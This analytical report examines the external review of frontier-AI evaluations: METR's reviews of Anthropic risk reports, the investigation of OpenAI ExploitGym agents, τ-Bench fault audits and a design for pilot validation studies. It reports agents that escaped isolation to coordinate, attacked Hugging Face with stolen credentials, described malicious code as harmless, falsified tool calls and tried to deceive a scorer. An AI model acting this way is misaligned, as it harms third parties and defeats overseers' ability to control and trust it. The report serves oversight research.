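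Anthropic could veto publication of the 2026 reviews but did not. It let METR say publicly throughout that the reviews were under way, so the public could have noticed if one was never published. The Opus 4.6 review had one redaction, which reworded a minor issue, and the review of the automated research section had none. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

Reviews also depend on someone asking for them. The commentator Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, was entitled to request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

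### Reading the Hugging Face transcripts

In July 2026, while OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and many of them attacked Hugging Face. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. They had seven agreed questions to answer, and checking OpenAI's public account was outside their remit. Their work is closest to a fresh reading, but they were investigating an incident rather than reproducing earlier findings, so they had no original to compare it with.

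They had planned one two-day visit to OpenAI but made three visits, totaling six days. On the first two, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. A keyword search like this can find attackers, but it can't show what share of the agents took part.

The investigators asked how OpenAI had built the dataset, and their second report listed gaps in its coverage. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for traces of the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. This brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators could then examine 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and found that over 90% of them had joined it. If OpenAI had not invited the team back, any such estimate would have relied on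 transcripts selected for signs of the attack.

To test whether the new set was complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from a copy of the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. This kind of check can reveal missing runs because it starts from a record outside the transcripts. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts were missing small portions, so the dataset contained only a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

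With a sample of 100, such figures are approximate. If the investigators had found 91 of the messages, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 95%. The test also depends on the copy of the board that OpenAI made on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that contained the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. They also found that agents had communicated by other routes, which the copy did not cover.

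The 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified tool calls made up about 7% of the total.

### What the transcripts left out

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about their understanding of the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why the agents responded so readily to requests on the board. The transcripts don't show this training, so someone who read only them might be quicker to call the collaboration spontaneous.

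Many agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them if they had obtained an answer by a forbidden route. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer. According to METR, OpenAI disclosed that it was not running such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting answers they already had. A reviewer could have learned from the transcripts what the agents believed, but would have needed OpenAI's information to learn that they were wrong.

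During their first two visits, the investigators took "PHASEONE", which appeared in messages and in the agents' reasoning, for a phase of one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. The agent that started the board had named itself after its task, and a second agent with the same task later took a similar name. While active, the second agent sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board. The investigators had therefore mistaken one of the main organisers for a stage in a plan, which mattered because one of the seven questions was how the agents had collaborated. A team that made only one short visit might well have published the mistake.

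The investigators could not read everything themselves because most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if the average were only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

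One AI reader overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of these errors for some time, and they expect that others remain.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it sound harmless. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another AI reader review the case, it suggested that the first reader might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been an especially poor choice of reader, since it was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident.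 METR noticed no outright lies in its analysis but was not confident it would have detected them.

The results also depended on how strictly the behavior was defined. An AI classifier found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of interfering with the scorer. Both figures could be accurate, since they measured slightly different things.

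The investigators thought that a human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors, but that an investigation of this size would have been infeasible in six days without AI. Both judgments seem right. A review of this scale needs well-preserved transcripts, computing power, a way to test the AI readers' work, and time for the reviewers to discover their own misunderstandings.

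### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased other passages. They put each paraphrase in special brackets and used a second kind where they weren't sure what the original meant. The labelling is careful, but it doesn't let readers check the paraphrases against the originals. The limit on excerpts matters most for conclusions about motive, such as the finding that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

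More broadly, critics thought that three people were too few and the scope was too narrow. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, longer than the dates Fortune gave, although nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded questions about whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The investigators also had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not rerun it under different conditions, which is the obvious way to test an explanation of its behaviour.

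The most serious objection concerns independence. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of the scope and terms. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Critics argued that an evaluator cannot be fully independent of a company if its future access depends on that company's goodwill, and that OpenAI got credit for an outside investigation without accepting the scrutiny that should come with one.

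METR addressed part of this itself, acknowledging that it depends on good working relationships with companies and that a damaging report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It said these considerations had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stood by its substantive conclusions. It took no payment apart from the credits. It praised OpenAI for involving outsiders before finishing its own investigation, answering questions openly and supplying more data on request. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the missing model either.

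OpenAI's conduct during the investigation supports some of this defence. It could have limited the team to two days and 285 transcripts, but it later provided more data, which exposed weaknesses in the first dataset. But the critics are right about the structure, as the investigators' candour partly confirms. If concern for future access affected the editing, readers have more reason to trust the report's counts of agents and messages than its tone towards OpenAI.

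Comparing the report with OpenAI's account would not settle the matter, because that account drew partly on the investigators' work. A better test would be to give another team the same transcripts, the copy of the message board and the seven questions, but not the answers. That would be a reproduction, and it would require OpenAI's permission but not the missing model.

### Two separate readings of τ-Bench

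Kirgis and colleagues analyzed τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an AI agent must follow a written policy while dealing with a simulated airline customer. They had the full instructions, the agents' logs and final submissions, and the answer key, so they needed no private answers from any company. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks where the more capable agents did relatively badly. They then asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether runs marked as failures should have counted as correct, and checked each task by hand.

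They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. They learned only after finishing that Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, a team at Amazon, had reported many of the same problems in 2025, so the overlap is good evidence that those problems are real. An appendix by Kirgis and colleagues compares the two lists.

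| | Amazon team found a fault | Amazon team found none |
|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues found a fault | 20 tasks | 5 tasks (2, 13, 28, 37 and 45) |
| Kirgis and colleagues found none | 4 tasks (4, 6, 14 and 22) | 21 tasks |

The teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, or 82%. Because each found faults in about half the tasks, the agreement expected by chance is 50%, and Cohen's kappa is 0.64. Agreement on positive cases is also 82%. With only 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for kappa is wide, from about 0.43 to 0.85.

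The two teams found faults in nearly the same share of tasks, 50% and 48%, but both teams found a fault in only 40%, and at least one did in 58%. Someone who wants to remove the bad tasks needs to know which ones they are, and would remove nine more if one team's objection were enough than if both had to object.

Even so, agreement was higher than in most of the studies of interpretive labels, probably because the question was easier. If an answer key requires the agent to cancel a ticket and the policy forbids the cancellation, a reader can find the conflict by comparing the two passages, without deciding what a model knew or intended. The result is therefore encouraging for findings that can be checked by comparing documents, but it is weaker evidence about findings like "the model misled the user".

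Some of the nine disagreements look more like oversights than differences of principle. Kirgis and colleagues say that the answer key for both task 45 and task 46 awards a certificate that the policy doesn't allow, but the Amazon team flagged only task 46. Both teams objected to several tasks in which the answer key requires a cancellation without a valid reason, but only Kirgis and colleagues objected to task 28, which they put in the same category.

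Tasks 13 and 37 may have a different explanation. In both, the simulated customer departed from the intended request. In task 37, the customer cancelled a booking instead of asking for a certificate. A language model plays the customer, so it may behave differently from run to run. The two teams examined the same tasks but not necessarily the same transcripts, and a team whose simulated customers made the intended requests would have had less reason to object. The comparison is therefore partly a reproduction and partly a replication, which makes the disagreements harder to interpret.

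The four tasks that only the Amazon team flagged are harder to assess. Kirgis and colleagues give a category and a short description for each fault they found, but leave the entry blank for tasks they cleared. A reader of the appendix can't tell whether they considered an objection to task 4 and rejected it, or never thought of it. A one-line reason for each cleared task would have settled this, at least for tasks that either an AI judge or the other team had flagged.

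Those four tasks also affect how accurate the AI judges appear. Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues confirmed 24 of them, a precision of 73%. The other nine included all four tasks that only the Amazon team considered faulty. If a fault found by either team counts, 28 of the 33 flags were right, a precision of 85%. By the same standard, GPT-5's precision rises from 66% to 74%. Some of the judges' apparent false alarms may therefore have been real faults that the human checkers missed, or cases on which careful people disagree.

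Kirgis and colleagues had an initial set of AI labels before their manual checks, so those labels could have influenced them. A strong influence should have made them agree with the AI judges noticeably more often than the Amazon team did, and there is little sign of that. Of the 50 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 40 and with the Amazon team on 41, while GPT-5 agreed with the two teams on 36 and 35 respectively. A small influence would be hard to detect with 50 tasks.

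The faults lowered scores substantially. The usual measure for this benchmark is the share of tasks that an agent passes on all five attempts. When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the 25 tasks, the average across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that agents passed, on average, less than 2% of the excluded tasks on all five attempts. Broken tasks would produce such a low rate, but it is weak evidence that these tasks were broken, because they had used very low pass rates to find candidates for exclusion. The Amazon team's separate list is stronger evidence and supports 20 of the 25 exclusions.

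## Designing and reporting a pilot validation study

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published pilot in which outsiders tried to reproduce a qualitative evaluation of a frontier model from preserved evidence alone. METR's reviewers got answers from the companies they were reviewing, and the two τ-Bench teams were looking for faults in a benchmark. A few other projects come close, and anyone planning such a pilot can learn from where they fall short.

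*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise on testing agents. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the tests and sent the results to institutes in other countries with guides for labelling them. The organisers kept an AI judge's assessments on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the human annotators. Australia, Japan and Korea also checked Singapore's labels for the English data. But the institutes discussed and refined the definitions together throughout, so the exercise can't show whether the guides would have been enough on their own.

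Apollo Research has agreed to a "pilot assessment", with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's researchers can explain the context to the assessors. Apollo may publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. A list of the findings that Apollo established independently would be weak evidence of how far the records suffice, because the assessors might not have known where to look without the explanations.

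*QuAD* (2026) presents software for assessing the quality of qualitative data and tests it with three outside evaluators, who read the raw responses and then the software's report on them. They found the report understandable and useful, but without a comparison group, the test can't show whether the report helped more than reading the responses alone. The evaluators also said they hadn't understood the purpose of the judgements in the first step, and the paper leaves those judgements out of its analysis. A pilot is a good way to find this kind of problem with little effort.

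Some researchers expect their records to pass such a test. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, the three research teams kept their codings as an audit trail, which they say would let an independent researcher retrace the path from transcripts to conclusions. They expect that researcher to find convergent but not identical themes. That prediction is reasonable, but testing it requires giving the trail to someone who was not involved in the study.

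### What a pilot can settle

In *CONSORT 2010 statement*, Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016) extended a widely used checklist for reporting randomised medical trials to cover pilots. They define a feasibility study as research into whether a future trial can be done, whether it should be done, and how. In a pilot, researchers investigate the same questions by running all or part of the future trial on a smaller scale. The checklist is for pilots that assign participants to groups at random, but they say much of it could be adapted for others.

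In an outside review of AI evaluations, the larger trial would estimate how often findings reproduce. The pilot can show whether reviewers who weren't involved in the evaluation can reach a verdict from the package, how many hours they need, and where the documentation is inadequate. A few cases are enough, because if one competent reviewer can't tell which log belongs to which run, the package has a fault even if other reviewers can.

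A pilot can't show how often findings reproduce in general. It covers too few findings, and the evaluators who volunteer their packages probably keep better records than most. Adding more volunteers would narrow the margin of error without removing that bias.

Under the checklist from Eldridge and colleagues, researchers identify the study as a pilot in the title, state its specific objectives, and define a measurement for each objective in advance. They also explain how they chose the number of participants and report any criteria they set beforehand for deciding whether to go on to a larger trial. Mellor, Albury and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design*, describe such criteria as a guide to whether and how the larger trial should go ahead. Without these criteria, researchers who want to continue can usually find some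 result that seems to justify it.

### A worked design

Suppose a coordinator has packages from five evaluations, each by a different evaluator. The coordinator uses one to tune the instructions and the other four for the pilot itself, selecting five findings from each of the four write-ups by a rule fixed in advance. Nine reviewers who had no part in the evaluations judge all 20 findings. They can't contact the original evaluators, and the coordinator answers only practical questions, such as how to open a file.

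For each evaluation, the coordinator randomly divides the reviewers into three groups of three:

| Group | What the reviewers receive |
|---|---|
| Records only | Logs, settings and run list |
| Write-up only | Write-up and codebook |
| Full package | Everything |

The records-only group first answers neutral questions, such as what the model told the user about its last check. All three groups then receive the findings as bare sentences and give each one a verdict. Drawing new groups for each evaluation makes it less likely that one unusually strict reader will affect the same group throughout.

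Each evaluation has six reviewers who see the logs, which makes 24 reviews with logs and 12 without. If a review with logs takes ten hours and one without takes an hour, the pilot needs about 250 hours of reading. A smaller version has three reviewers, one in each group, who swap groups between evaluations. This could still show whether the workflow is possible, but with one reader per group, it would be hard to separate the effect of the material from the effect of the reader's habits.

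The number of reviewers also determines which faults the pilot is likely to find. If a fault in one package would stop one reviewer in five, the chance that it stops at least one of the six who see the logs is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. With only two such reviewers, as in the smaller version, the chance is 36%. A pilot report should justify its sample size with this kind of reasoning.

If nine people can't all read four packages, the coordinator can divide the work so that every pair of reviewers shares the same number of packages. With four reviewers and six packages, for example, each pair would review one package together and each reviewer would read three. This arrangement, which statisticians call a balanced incomplete block design, keeps any disagreement figure from depending on one unusual pair. *Evaluation of large language model performance in assessing health economic study quality*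 used a version of it to assign two reviewers to each paper, neither of whom could see the other's assessments.

Here are possible criteria for the nine-reviewer design, with illustrative thresholds that a coordinator would adjust to the budget and the stakes.

| Measurement | Go on | Revise first | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with logs that reach a verdict on every finding, out of 24 | 20 or more | 12 to 19 | Fewer than 12 |
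| Median hours for a review with logs | Up to 12 | More than 12, up to 25 | More than 25 |
| Findings that most full-package reviewers call undecidable, out of 20 | Up to 4 | 5 to 10 | More than 10 |
| Planted false findings that full-package reviewers reject, out of 24 judgements | 18 or more | 12 to 17 | Fewer than 12 |

"Cannot be decided from the package" counts as a verdict in the first row, because a reviewer who reaches it has completed the workflow. The share of findings that reproduce is left out of the table for two reasons. A low share could mean that the evaluators overclaimed, which would be a good reason to run the larger trial. Also, a coordinator whose funding depended on a high share would have a motive to pick easy findings.

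### Planting false findings

Reviewers may accept a finding because they checked it or because it sounded plausible. In the human validation for *Inter-Agent Influence*, annotators who saw the AI judge's findings called 76% to 89% of them correct, depending on the type of finding, but agreed with one another barely more often than expected by chance. These results could mean that the judge was usually right or that the annotators tended to say yes.

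A coordinator can tell these apart by adding findings that are known to be false. In the invented evaluation, the model claimed success in 9 of the 60 runs with a failed test. The coordinator could add an easy false finding by changing the 9 to 19, which anyone who recounts the runs will catch. A harder one would be that the model was deceptive in a run where it never received the error message. Every quotation would be accurate, but the finding would be false. The study needs both kinds, because a reviewer who catches only the easy ones has checked the arithmetic but not the interpretation.

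The planted errors belong in the list of findings and the write-up rather than the logs. Altering the logs would test whether reviewers can detect forgery, which is a different skill, and would damage the evidence for everything else.

A plant is useful only if it is false, and for interpretive findings that can be disputed. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a way to check. The researchers inserted one realistic flaw into experiment designs from published papers, to test whether AI models could find it. Human reviewers saw the original and altered designs side by side and chose the sounder one, or "Unclear". They were then told the flaw and rated it valid, ambiguous or invalid. This order matters because someone who already knows the intended flaw can easily be persuaded that it's serious. Before a pilot, two people from outside the review could do the same with each plant and a true version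 of the finding. The coordinator would then keep only the plants that both rated valid.

The design above has two plants in each evaluation, so the three full-package reviewers make 24 judgements about plants. If they decided whether to reject each finding by tossing a coin, they would reach the threshold of 18 only about 1% of the time. But reviewers who rejected every finding would also pass, so the list needs a few statements that are certainly true, such as "the test tool reported one failure in run 17".

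The reviewers should know that some findings may be false, but not how many. Knowing this will make them more suspicious, so the pilot will probably overstate how many errors they would catch in an ordinary review. Keeping the planted errors secret would be more realistic, but it would mean deceiving people who are giving up days of their time, and some would notice anyway. The original evaluators must also agree, because the write-up will contain false claims under their names. After the reviewers give their verdicts, the coordinator should identify every planted error to everyone involved.

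### What the comparison groups isolate

The full-package and write-up-only groups differ only in whether they have the records. If the full-package group rejects many more plants, the records are helping reviewers detect them. If the two groups reject about the same number, either the reviewers with the records aren't using them or the plants are too hard to detect.

The full-package and records-only groups differ in whether they have the documentation. A higher acceptance rate in the full-package group could mean that the write-up helped its readers find evidence the others missed, or that it talked them into the conclusion. The plants help to separate these explanations, as in this invented result:

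| Group | Original findings accepted | Planted findings accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-up only | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Records only | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Full package | 85% | 15% | 70 points |

Here the documentation raises acceptance of the original findings by 25 percentage points and acceptance of the plants by only 5, which suggests that it mostly helped readers find real evidence. If the full-package group had accepted 60% of the plants, compared with 10% among people without the documentation, the documentation would seem to persuade readers to accept planted findings. The gap between acceptance of the original findings and acceptance of the plants doesn't measure accuracy, because we don't know whether all the original findings are true.

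The write-up-only and records-only groups differ in access to both the write-up and the records, so comparing them directly can't isolate the effect of either. The write-up-only group is still useful as a baseline. If people who have seen no logs accept 90% of the findings, a similar rate among people with logs is weak evidence that the logs support them.

This design includes the codebook in the documentation, so it can't separate the effect of the definitions from the effect of the argument. A fourth group given only the records and the codebook could separate them, but would require more reviewers.

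### Keeping the tuning material out of the results

The coordinator will have to try out the instructions before the pilot, because reviewers will misunderstand a verdict or the form will have no space for a finding they only half accept. Rewriting the instructions is sensible, but the findings that prompted the changes are no longer a fair test, since the new instructions were written to handle them.

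*The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for editing office documents, proposes an independent validation in which two reviewers would assess 72 preregistered records without seeing the automatic verdicts. It recommends calibrating the rubric on separate examples. The paper labels the validation as proposed and not conducted, so that readers don't mistake the plan for a result.

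The worked design uses the fifth evaluation for calibration. Suppose reviewers reproduce 12 of the 20 findings in the pilot, or 60%, and all 5 findings used for tuning. Pooling them gives 17 of 25, or 68%, but the extra 8 points come entirely from cases the coordinator had already fixed. If a serious problem forces a change halfway through the pilot, the report should give the results before and after the change separately.

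### Showing the uncertainty

Suppose the full-package group reproduces 16 of the 20 findings. The simplest 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 62% to 98%. That method works badly in small samples. For 20 out of 20 it gives an interval of zero width, as if a pilot could prove that every finding reproduces. The Wilson interval avoids this. If *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of findings and *z* is 1.96, its limits are

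[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 16 of 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Evaluators would be overstating about two findings in five at the lower end and fewer than one in ten at the upper end. For 20 of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%.

Even the Wilson interval is too narrow if findings from the same evaluation tend to succeed or fail together, as they will if they share a codebook or a missing file. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the total number of findings by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of findings per evaluation and *ρ* is the correlation between two findings from the same evaluation. The table assumes *ρ* is 0.2.

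| Where the 20 findings come from | Equivalent number of independent findings | 95% interval for 80% reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 20 evaluations, 1 finding each | 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 4 evaluations, 5 findings each | 11 | 51% to 94% |
| 1 evaluation, 20 findings | 4 | 34% to 97% |

The last row is optimistic, because the coordinator cannot estimate *ρ* from only one evaluation. A pilot on a single evaluation can still test the workflow, but its reproduction rate applies only to that evaluation.

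Comparisons between groups are also uncertain. If the full-package group reproduces 17 of 20 findings and the records-only group reproduces 12, the difference is 25 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −3 to 48. A pilot of this size could reveal a very large effect, such as write-up-only readers accepting nearly every plant. For smaller effects, it mainly shows that the comparison is practical.

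Some pilots make no estimates. *REMORA* (2026) tested a voice-based memory assistant on ten people and states that the sample "supports description only", so it reports no inferential statistics from the pilot. This is a reasonable choice and fits the checklist, in which authors give the uncertainty of any estimate they make. A pilot can report that reviewers reproduced 16 of the 20 findings without giving an interval, because this only describes what happened, but the claim that "80% of findings reproduce" is an estimate and needs one.

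A pilot may also be too small for an agreement statistic. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI software that writes up medical consultations. A physician had judged 29 of 30 items to be genuine. According to the paper, if a second reader had reviewed a dozen of the same items, the agreement coefficient would have been undefined, zero or negative. When one reader gives every shared item the same label, kappa is undefined if the other reader also uses only that label, and zero otherwise. The researchers therefore gave an independent clinician new items. This meant more items were checked, but it can't show whether the two clinicians would agree about the same item. For a small pilot of AI reviews, it is better to publish the counts for each pair of readers and leave out kappa.

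### How 13 items became 312

Researchers can also make a small sample look large by multiplying it. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how information about a user affects an AI agent's research. They changed one fact about the user and had AI judges label whether the agent's searches and recommendations reflected it. They report a protocol for checking the labels, in which four graduate students and an adjudicator went through two rounds of 312 items each.

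The numbers for that check come from a much smaller audit. The surviving records cover 13 items, and two reviewers agreed on 8 of them (61.5%). Liu and colleagues multiplied the counts by 24 to match the larger protocol.

| | Preserved audit | Scaled figures |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 13 | 312 |
| Reviewers agreed | 8 | 192 |
| Share | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| 95% Wilson interval | 36% to 82% | 56% to 67% |

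The percentages are identical, but an interval calculated from the scaled counts is less than a quarter as wide. The interval narrows even more for items that the AI judges had given a definite label. Both reviewers matched all 4 of those in the audit, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 51%. A reader who took that result to cover all 96 such items in the scaled total would calculate a lower limit of 96%.

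Liu and colleagues disclose all of this. They write that the scaled accounting "is not a new item-level validation", and they give the recovered records in an appendix. But readers may quote the table's count of 192/312 without that warning. Reporting 8 of 13 in the main text would have been simpler and more accurate.

A pilot of outside reviews can overstate its sample size by counting each reviewer's judgment as a separate finding. If three reviewers each judge the same 20 findings and accept 16, a coordinator might report 48 of 60, with an interval of 68% to 88%, even though the pilot covers only 20 findings. Extra reviewers give a better idea of how readers vary, but they add little evidence about how often findings reproduce. The plan should therefore state how to combine the reviewers' answers into one verdict per finding, for example by accepting a finding if at least two of the three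 reviewers accept it.

### What to report

- **Reviewers' ties.** The report should identify who chose, approved and paid the reviewers, as well as their links to the developer and the original evaluator. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the November 2026 assessments of OpenAI because in many cases the company approves each member of the team and can choose which employees they speak to. (The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The word "independent" also needs a definition. In *One note in three*, it means that the clinician was not an author and had no involvement in the study at any stage, and the paper adds that it makes no claim about how the authors found the clinician.

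- **Questions asked.** Readers need the exact wording of every question, the language, and what each group had in front of it. They also need the log of questions that reviewers wanted to put to the original evaluator. Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. For *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of how AI companions describe themselves, a judge assessed the same 398 pairs of items with a Japanese prompt and an English translation of it. It labelled 5.8% of the pairs redundant with the Japanese prompt and 0.3% with the English one.

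- **Changes between rounds.** Each version of the instructions should have a date, a reason for the change and its own results. The report should also account for everyone and everything that dropped out, including people who declined to take part, reviewers who gave up, and findings or plants that the coordinator removed. If nine reviewers finish and six others gave up because they couldn't open the logs, a completion rate based on the nine would hide the pilot's most useful result.

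- **Failures by cause.** For each finding that did not fully reproduce, the report should say whether the cause was missing evidence, an unclear rule, a reader's error or a real difference of judgement. It should count the underlying faults as well as the findings. If four findings fail because of one missing file, the evaluator has one thing to fix before the larger trial. If four fail for four different reasons, the workflow probably needs another pilot.

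- **Raw labels.** The report should include every reviewer's label for every finding from before any discussion, with names removed if necessary. Two coders for *Where the Evidence Lives* agreed on only 58 of 100 pairs. The study's main estimate was about a third when the researchers used only those 58 pairs as the reference, but between half and three fifths when they used either coder's labels for all 100. Discarding the disputed pairs therefore gave a result lower than either coder's, not a compromise between them, and someone with only the agreed labels couldn't have discovered this. Missing outputs can also make an error permanent. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, report that the scoring program in one of their experiments had counted spurious matches as correct. They could not rescore the original comparison, because nobody had kept the outputs it needed.
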